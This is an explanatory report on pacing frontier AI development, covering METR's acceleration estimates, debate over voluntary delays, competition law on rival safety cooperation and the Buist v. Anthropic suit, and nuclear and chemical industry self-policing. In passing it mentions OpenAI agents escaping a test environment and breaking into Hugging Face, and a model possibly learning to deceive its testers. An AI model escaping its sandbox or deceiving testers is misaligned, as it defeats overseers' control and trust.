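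METR relied heavily on an index that combines the results of many tests. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when other companies' models were included. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3.

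The cause is less certain than the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

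A six-week delay looks smaller when a company is improving its models faster than before. A company that works at twice its old rate but does no capability work for six weeks of the year still makes as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. At 1.3 times the old rate, it makes about 60 weeks' worth. Anthropic delayed only one stage of training for one generation of models, so the effect on its progress is probably smaller than that of a complete halt. The effect might be larger if the new model would have greatly sped up later research.

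METR finished its measurement before Anthropic announced the delay, so its figures cannot show whether the delay worked, but they do provide a baseline. If METR repeated the measurement in 2027 with the same method, a fall towards the old rate would be good evidence of pacing, provided that Anthropic had not run out of ideas or chips.

Other evidence is easier to get but less informative:

| Evidence | What it could show | What was known in early December 2026 |
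|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Whether customers wait longer for new models | Leading developers released new models throughout the autumn |
| Start dates of training | Whether a company gave up time on a particular model | Anthropic's next generation would start at least six weeks late |
| Total computing power used for research and training | Whether a pause slows the company or only moves its work elsewhere | OpenAI's total for reinforcement learning barely fell in one week of restrictions |
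| Capability scores, including unreleased models | How fast models are improving | Anthropic's had improved at about twice the earlier rate |

Individual projects have started late or paused, but nothing here shows that AI as a whole is advancing more slowly. It was too early to expect such evidence in the first week of December, because a delay that began in November could hardly have affected the capabilities of finished models by then.

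Secrecy may make the evidence hard to get even later. Anthropic removed from the public assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since publishing research methods could make the race faster. But a rival might need to see the same details before it believes that Anthropic has slowed down.

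Anthropic also described its speed differently in public and in private. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the speedup had exceeded two. The public statement was defensible because Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it gave rivals and regulators a less accurate picture than the private version did.

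METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Allowing for expected progress is sensible, because a company that waits for proof may find out too late, but it also gives the company wide discretion over when to declare that it has met the threshold.

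### Should the companies have done more?

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, responded to the September statements by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election tactic. Regulatory capture means that firms shape rules to their own advantage, and rules on pacing could well protect the current leaders from newcomers.

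The challenge is partly fair, because both companies could delay their own training without anybody's permission. Both did, OpenAI before the challenge and Anthropic after it. Anthropic's delay also came after the November elections, when an election tactic would have been of little use. A short delay doesn't rule out that the companies also want rules that favour them, but the lack of a longer one doesn't show that they were insincere. In Gan's model, restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule, so a company might sincerely want the rule and still refuse to restrain itself much without it.

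Sacks also warned that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. If he is right, a company that fully met the challenge would harm national security. Amodei accepts part of this argument, so he ties pacing to the size of the American lead and thinks stopping altogether is both infeasible and undesirable.

Other critics think Amodei is asking for too little. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how one careful company can improve the rest. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this "race to the top" works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

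The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this admission undermines the strategy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic pulls its rivals into two races at once, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. That is a bad trade if the best practices in the industry are still far from adequate, as he believes. Anthropic could also push others to improve their practices from second place, though with somewhat less influence. Mowshowitz also objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that good choices can make the risks very small.

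Mowshowitz's sense of urgency explains much of the disagreement. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates might be wrong or that bottlenecks might appear. On that timeline, six weeks is a small benefit and keeping up with the frontier does a lot of harm. Having Anthropic stay in front and persuade the others makes more sense to someone who expects progress to remain manageable for several years.

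The recruitment argument is believable for practices that job candidates can see and admire, but it is less clear that it applies to a slower pace. Some researchers might prefer a slower company, and Coxon left Anthropic partly for that reason. Others join a frontier developer because they want to build the most capable models first, and a rival could use Anthropic's delay to recruit them.

Anthropic alone decided that six weeks or 14 days was right, and the people a mistake would harm had no vote. Both companies seem to accept that outsiders should be involved. Amodei wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and OpenAI wants democratic governance of the most advanced systems. Until a government sets a limit, each company has to choose some pace, and a slower one at least leaves others more time to intervene. But modest voluntary delays could also make a legal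 limit seem unnecessary.

An easier argument to accept is that pacing saves time in the end because slower work runs into fewer problems. OpenAI's experience that summer gives this some support. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company had to rebuild much of its research environment, and it acknowledged great cost and delays to its research. Monitoring the tests from the start would have used computing power, but might well have delayed the research less than the accident did.

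Where this argument is right, a company has a selfish reason to be careful and needs no promise from its rivals. Care would also bring more capable models sooner, which is the opposite of what Amodei wants pacing to do. A precaution that delays a developer by months and mostly protects other people is a harder case, because a company that takes it does fall behind.

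## Does competition law allow rivals to agree on safety?

When Amodei called on AI developers to slow down in September 2026, he also asked the US government to permit some of the conversations that a slowdown would require. Six days later, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claimed that the companies had already agreed to slow down and that the agreement was illegal.

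Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict competition, but AI developers can still do a good deal of safety work together. Agreeing to limit the speed of development is much riskier legally, because it resembles the agreements that courts treat most harshly.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. According to Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025*, the main issues in a case are often whether the firms made an agreement and which of two standards the court should use to judge it.

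Firms make an agreement when they commit themselves to a common plan, even if they sign nothing, and a court can infer that commitment from their behaviour. In 1939 the Supreme Court found an agreement among film distributors that had complied with a cinema operator's demands. The operator had sent them all the same letter, which named every recipient, so each distributor knew that the others had been asked for the same terms.

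Firms may also act alike independently. If Google postpones a model because Anthropic's delay reduces the pressure on Google to release, the two have not made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint against regional telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each had its own reasons not to expand. A plaintiff needs facts that point to an agreement, not just to similar behaviour. Unspoken restraint in a repeated game, where each firm is careful because it expects the other to respond, is therefore usually legal in the United States.

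Some agreements between rivals are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without asking why the firms made them or what effects they had. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

Courts don't condemn all limits on output outright. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a Supreme Court case about televised college football, where the Court applied the rule of reason because sports teams can't compete at all without agreeing on some rules. The Court also said that judges may hesitate to condemn a type of arrangement they have little experience with. AI developers could fairly say that courts have little experience with joint pauses. They would find it harder to argue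 that their product depends on a pause, since they already sell models without one.

The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases under section 1. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can bring civil cases, and a private plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had made a subscription worth $1 a month less to ten million customers for a year, their loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. Any one of the companies that agreed to the slowdown could have to pay the full award.

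### Article 101 in the European Union

The European equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, and it mentions limits on technical development. It also covers "concerted practices", a looser category that can include rivals telling one another their plans. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

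Article 101 exempts agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions must be indispensable to achieving it, and the firms must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A joint programme of safety tests could meet all four. It would be hard for a pause to meet the last condition if every leading developer joined, and the pause might not work if one stayed out.

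The Commission's 2023 guidelines allow firms to count some benefits to society as a whole if the customers who bear the restriction largely overlap with the people who benefit. This could help firms justify an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe, because AI users would be among the victims.

Firms have to judge for themselves whether they meet the EU's conditions, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. The EU's only soft safe harbour for standards that competitors set together covers sustainability. The Commission can answer a novel question with an informal letter, but the letter does not bind a court. If the US government granted Amodei's request, the companies could still face a case in Europe.

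### From shared research to a shared speed limit

The legal risk depends on how much each developer gives up its freedom to decide what to sell and when.

| Form of cooperation | Example | What could make it illegal | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Anthropic explains to Google how it detects deception in a model | Product plans passed on with the research | Low |
| Sharing incident data | OpenAI explains to rivals how its agents escaped a test environment | Details that reveal a coming model or its release date | Low if the data are narrow |
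| Common tests | Developers design one test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon | A test designed to keep newcomers out | Low if any developer can use the test |
| Common release conditions | Nobody releases a model that fails the test | Developers give up their own decisions about when to sell | High |
| Joint limit on speed | Every developer caps the computing power it uses for training | The agreement directly limits output | Highest |

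Sharing research, incident data and tests carries little legal risk if firms leave out prices, customers and release dates. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks courts would probably uphold most such work under the rule of reason. But safety information can also be commercial information. A developer that lets a rival test an unreleased model reveals what it will soon sell. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, but only those already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why they left out unreleased models.

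An alliance faces a greater legal risk if its members exchange more than technical warnings. An article in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, described a group of large companies that planned to share sensitive information and best practices to protect the internet's underlying systems. It warned that even a well-intentioned alliance of this kind risks breaking section 1. Members of the Frontier Model Forum face a smaller risk of the same kind when they warn one another about new capabilities.

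The legal risk rises sharply when developers move from common tests to common release conditions. Developers that share a test all learn from the results, but each still decides for itself what to do about a bad one. If they promise not to release a model that fails, customers can no longer bargain with one developer by threatening to switch to another.

Two researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed such a scheme in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and the other developers hear about the result. They stop work on similar models too, and everyone resumes once the safety thresholds are met. Felstead's 2025 paper compares four versions of the scheme:

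- If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure but without a promise, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If the developers sign a contract to stop, a court might treat it as a plain limit on output and condemn it outright.
- If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the risk is lower, particularly if the auditor is independent and applies objective thresholds. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
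- If a law requires developers to stop, obeying it does not break competition law.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and ways to verify them, would also prove to a court that the developers had an agreement. A vaguer understanding would be legally safer but easier to break.

Conditional promises are also risky. Anthropic's offer in June 2026 to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same somewhat resembles an invitation to agree. If Google and OpenAI announced that they accepted it, a plaintiff would have a much stronger case than if all three had slowed down without mentioning one another. This risk is unfortunate because such promises let a company show restraint without rivals taking advantage of it.

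OpenAI's promise in its charter to help a careful rival has a similar problem. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's permission, but the rival would have to accept its help, and working out the terms could create an agreement to limit output. In a 2021 article in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield saw tension between this kind of promise and EU law, but argued that careful design could reconcile much of the cooperation AI developers might want with competition law. That seems right for research and tests, but an agreement to slow development is harder to redesign because its whole purpose is to limit output.

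### When firms say that competition is dangerous

The most important precedent for a safety pact is a 1978 Supreme Court case about engineers. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule that in effect banned competitive bidding, which it defended by saying that price competition would lead to shoddy designs and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry couldn't defend a restraint by arguing that competition in its field was too dangerous.

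This is a serious obstacle for an AI pause. In the earlier example of two firms that can be careful or rush, society gains 18 when both become careful, and 10 of that gain is harm that outsiders avoid. A court that followed the engineers' case strictly would not count that 10, although preventing the harm is the best reason for the agreement.

The companies could argue that AI is different because the harm might be catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything. Felstead sees some merit in this argument, but a bad bridge also injures people who did not hire the engineer, so the difference is mainly scale. The developers might do better to argue that a common test helps competition by showing customers which models are safe. This argument works well for tests but much less well for a pause.

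Judges have good reason to be wary of safety arguments, because firms have used joint work on public protection to hold protection back. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over a joint programme on pollution controls. The companies shared research and patents, but the government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing and fitting the equipment, so that none would get ahead of the others.

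One allegation concerned California, which wanted exhaust controls on new cars. The government said the carmakers had agreed to tell the state that they could not fit the controls before the 1967 models. After California approved devices from independent manufacturers, the carmakers found that they could equip their 1966 models. The companies settled the case in 1969 without admitting guilt, so no trial tested the evidence. They accepted limits on their cooperation and had to make patents available to others.

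The European Commission had stronger evidence against German carmakers half a century later. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler, Volkswagen and BMW all admitted taking part in the cartel, but Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed it. They had held technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. For more than five years, they avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. Among other things, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks, which limits how much exhaust a car can clean between refills.

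The Commission objected to only some of what the carmakers had done together. It had no concerns about their work on a standard filler neck for the tank or on quality standards for the fluid. AI developers could similarly share a test format without agreeing on how safe a model should be.

The carmakers' agreements discouraged any company from protecting the public better than the others. AI developers could do the same, for example by agreeing on one modest audit and then declining to do anything more thorough. It would help if a safety agreement stated that every member may exceed its requirements. That statement would not make a limit on how fast companies release models lawful under competition law, because the limit would still stop a company from offering a better model sooner.

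The California case suggests another danger, which is that regulators may not find out what is possible when companies act together. They often learn this from the one company willing to do it, and they have nobody to compare the companies with when all of them give the same answer. In California, independent manufacturers gave a different answer, but few outsiders know enough about frontier models to do the same for AI.

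### Buist v. Anthropic

The customers' lawsuit against the four AI companies tests how much rivals can say in public before a court will call it an agreement. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they seek triple damages, an order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial.

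The plaintiffs describe Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and the replies from Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis as acceptance. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less than it would have been under competition. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption from competition law, and they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that it is dangerous to leave AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" among powerful companies.

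The complaint relies on public statements and cites no leaked emails, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Plaintiffs usually can't demand a company's internal documents until a case is under way, so public statements were the evidence these plaintiffs could get within six days. The companies would also struggle to deny making them. The film distributors' case gives the plaintiffs some support too, because those distributors had all received the same open invitation.

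But the distributors then did what the letter asked, while none of the replies to Amodei named a speed, a starting date or a penalty. A court may conclude that the leaders shared an opinion, which is legal.

On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Eastman (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* that the plaintiffs think coordination began months before September. Lehane's statement looks more useful to them than the earlier exchange of compliments online, because private work between rivals is better evidence of an agreement. But that work might have been about shared tests, which would probably be legal, and Lehane did not name Musk's company.

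The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. The first claim is weak because a careful company asks for permission before it acts, and companies would stop asking if courts treated such requests as admissions.

The four companies have several possible defences:

| Defence | What supports it | What weakens it |
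|---|---|---|
| They made no agreement | The replies contained no shared limit on speed | Three of the companies had worked together beforehand |
| They were asking for government action, which the law protects | Amodei and Altman both wanted a role for government | Asking for a rule does not protect a private agreement made in the meantime |
| The court should use the rule of reason | No court has judged a safety pause before | The engineers' case limits what counts as a benefit |
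| Customers lost nothing | Leading developers kept releasing better models all autumn | The plaintiffs also want to prevent future harm |

Good evidence supports the last defence. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown that had already hurt customers. The plaintiffs could present Anthropic's training delay in late November as the agreement taking effect, but Google and SpaceXAI do not appear to have followed, so the delay looks more like Anthropic's own decision.

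No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December 2026. If the court does not dismiss it, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal messages about the weeks of joint work. That prospect alone might discourage a company's lawyers from approving further safety meetings.

### Do the companies need a waiver?

Amodei wanted the government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman thought OpenAI could start its safety work without one.

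The two positions are more compatible than they sound. OpenAI can let evaluators into its offices, monitor its agents or delay a model without asking Anthropic or getting a waiver, but a common limit on speed would need a waiver or something like it. The lawyer Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* takes a view closer to Altman's, arguing that several existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

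Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Moat-digging means protecting a business from new competitors. The concern is reasonable because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop their models could also discuss how to keep a newcomer from catching up.

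Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted companies were sincere in asking for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. The two requests are compatible, because a company that wants everyone to slow down could reasonably accept either a law requiring a slowdown or permission to agree on one with its rivals. But both requests would also suit a company that wanted to protect its lead, so they are poor evidence of its motives.

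Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao object more strongly, calling the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026). They don't oppose safety talks, and they offer a way to structure them until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies at one stage of negotiations over the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). No exemption was in force when the customers sued in September.

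In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement among AI firms to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. According to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One expert feared a "slippery slope" without an exemption or guidance. The Chamber chose the experts and quoted them anonymously, so their reasons are more useful than the number who held each view.

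One respondent pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that reduced competition, which fits the carmaker cases. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it when technology changes, whereas a rule from Congress might soon become obsolete. A third wanted regulation instead, believing the developers had already shown that their incentives would not protect the public.

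One respondent also raised a problem with relying on existing law. If agencies approve a pause because it makes people safer, they are accepting less competition in exchange for a benefit unrelated to competition. The respondent doubted that the engineers' case allows this, and feared that agencies would then do the same for other social goals. An agency could promise not to sue over a pause, but that would not resolve the legal problem.

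The case for a broad exemption is therefore weak. Such an exemption would protect agreements that might go wrong as the carmakers' did, and most joint safety work doesn't need it. A narrow exemption for a verified, temporary pause is easier to defend, because ordinary law is least able to accommodate that kind of cooperation.

### Protection without a broad waiver

Developers and governments have several other options, and only some of them could cover a pause.

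| Route | What it offers | Main limit | Could it cover a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | A general account of how the Justice Department and FTC would judge safety work | It does not bind courts or private plaintiffs | Only partly |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's view of one proposed plan | It does not bind courts or private plaintiffs | Only partly |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and no tripling of damages | It excludes agreements that restrict sales | No, unless Congress changes it |
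| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A legal defence for companies that follow the agreement | The government must sponsor it | Possibly |

Guidance would be the quickest option. The Justice Department and FTC published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. The old guidelines included "safety zones" for firms with a combined market share of up to 20%, and for joint research if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. Felstead thinks that these limits would not help frontier developers but that the agencies could write a new safe harbour for AI safety research.

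By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and several commenters asked them to protect safety cooperation among AI developers. Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. Even good guidance would not have stopped the *Buist* plaintiffs, because private parties can sue over conduct that the government tolerates.

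A business review letter suits a company with a definite plan. The company describes what it wants to do, and the Justice Department replies that it has no present intention of suing, that it declines to state its intentions, or that it might sue. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI could ask about testing each other's unreleased models and list the product information their staff would not exchange. One of the Chamber's experts stressed that replies would have to be prompt. A letter that took a year would be of little use for a model that its developer plans to replace in months.

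Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, firms that carry out joint research under a contract and notify the Justice Department and FTC pay only the plaintiff's actual loss if they lose a private lawsuit. In the earlier example, notification could have reduced an award of $360 million to $120 million. The Act also guarantees that a court will use the rule of reason. Felstead thinks that joint safety work, such as testing, could qualify if the agreement is well drafted.

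The Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute a product, so it would not cover a promise to delay a release. Felstead proposes that Congress add an exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. This would give companies a chance to defend a pause in court, without making every pause legal.

Incident reports could have their own exemption from competition law. In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress allowed companies to exchange warnings about cyber threats without breaking competition law. That could cover an explanation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it might not cover a warning that a model had learned to deceive its testers. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would create a similar exemption for all serious risks from frontier models. This would be a modest change,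 and warnings about accidents seem unlikely to harm customers if companies leave out their commercial plans.

A joint pause might instead fit under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government prepare industry for war and other emergencies. Under section 708, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors if it finds a threat to national defence. The attorney general must also find that no approach less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the agreement can use it as a defence in an antitrust case. The Federal Emergency Management Agency created such an agreement in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

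The Act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defence, so a pause prompted by a model's hacking ability might qualify, but one prompted by a vague wish for slower progress probably would not. The agreement would expire after five years unless the government renewed it, and officials would oversee the companies' meetings. These limits would guard against another carmakers' cartel better than a waiver that lets the companies meet without officials present.

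The route depends on an administration that wants to use it, and in October 2026 the Trump administration was dismissing the companies' request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Article 101 would also still apply in the EU. Developers that wanted to agree to limit their speed would have to satisfy the European Commission or persuade European lawmakers to require the limit.

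## What do nuclear power and chemicals show about industries that police themselves?

Rivals can inspect one another's work and share lessons from accidents without breaking competition law. American nuclear utilities and chemical companies have both done so for decades, and both started after a disaster at one company turned the public against the whole industry. The utilities gave their inspectors real influence over how members ran their plants. The chemical companies at first trusted one another to report their own progress, and researchers found that members of their program cut pollution no faster than companies that had never joined.

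### Why one company's accident is everyone's problem

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The damage stayed almost entirely inside the plant, but the public reaction kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The commission studied nuclear power for lessons that oil companies could use. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) show that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People did not distinguish one company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

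*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the standard account of how nuclear utilities responded to Three Mile Island. The utilities were hostages in the sense that each one's future depended on how safely the others ran their reactors.

Suppose a safety measure costs one utility $15 million a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident. The accident would cost that utility $1 billion. It would also cost each of 25 others $100 million, through stricter rules and cancelled projects. The measure is worth only $10 million a year to the first utility, so that utility won't pay for it. It is worth $35 million a year to all 26 together, so the other 25 have good reason to press for it. Even as a group, though, the utilities would not count any uncompensated harm to neighbours.

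Concern for a shared reputation can also lead an industry to hide its problems, because the other 25 utilities lose money only when the public reacts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives an example from Three Mile Island. When the plant's owner sued the company that had built the reactor, damaging information about both companies started to come out. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

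In 1975 Congress gave reactor operators a shared financial stake in preventing accidents by requiring each of them to help pay for a major accident at any other. But Trout notes that they set up no effective body to check one another until after the Three Mile Island accident.

### How INPO inspects a nuclear plant

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board is made up mostly of their chief executives. It works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

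Around 2010, when the oil spill commission studied it, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. An inspection team had about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, then wrote up its findings. It examined maintenance, training and how well the plant's staff learned from mistakes, and it watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want managers to treat safety as box-ticking.

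The visiting inspectors take ideas home to their own plants. INPO also posts useful lessons on a private website for the whole industry, without naming the plant they came from.

INPO grades every site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president meets privately with the chief executives and shows them all the grades. About 40% of sites get a 1, and 10 to 15% get a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said the meeting gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other companies may then lend that plant some of their experts.

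Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, covers damage to their plants and also charges less for sites with good grades. It expects its customers to belong to INPO. A utility could leave INPO and try to arrange equally good oversight elsewhere, but none had ever done so.

All this takes money and skilled people. In 2010, INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, or nearly $1 million per reactor. It matched industry salaries to hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

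INPO had less authority at first. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged it during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then strengthened it.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

INPO's influence grew most after a confrontation with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the company's response and sent more inspectors and sterner letters. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned Philadelphia Electric's plan for restarting the plant. In 1988 several of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

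Trout, drawing on Rees, says INPO got two of these executives removed by passing damaging information to the NRC. INPO normally keeps its findings confidential, but it tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

The oil spill commission treats Peach Bottom as the point when utilities learned that INPO had real power. The case also shows the limits of peer pressure, because more than two years of private criticism failed to fix the plant, and it took a government order to stop the reactor. King and Lenox use Rees's phrase "regulatory gorilla in the closet" to describe the NRC's role.

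### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors have improved a great deal since the 1980s. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, gave the oil spill commission in 2010. A typical reactor had gone from producing 63% of its maximum output to 91%. Automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

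Ellis had an interest in presenting INPO as a success, but these physical measurements would be hard to distort much. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in a draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that almost every firm in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at the same time. Researchers therefore have no similar firms outside it for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after the same accident, and utilities had a financial reason to prevent breakdowns, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut.

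In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works for INPO, gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams. Cases like Peach Bottom are good evidence that INPO changed how some companies behaved. That very likely had some effect on safety, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

INPO's worst known failure came in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining still held in the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, while INPO teams visited regularly and NRC inspectors worked at the plant full time. The NRC had also let the plant keep running for several weeks past the date by which it first wanted the lid examined.

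Davis-Besse fits Critch and Krueger's warning that institutions working closely together can fail together. Each of the plant's overseers could be somewhat reassured by the presence of the others. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants not rigorously enough, and asks whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. Residents near a reactor can't judge this because INPO doesn't publish its grades.

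The regulator's record is also mixed. The watchdog group POGO's report *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* takes its title from an NRC official's complaint in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure. The NRC shut down Peach Bottom that same year, so it could be firm with one plant while being weak elsewhere.

### What the chemical companies promised

The main US trade association for chemical companies, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s. Canadian companies had started it in 1985. The association required every member to take part, and the programme's codes covered more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to preparing for emergencies.

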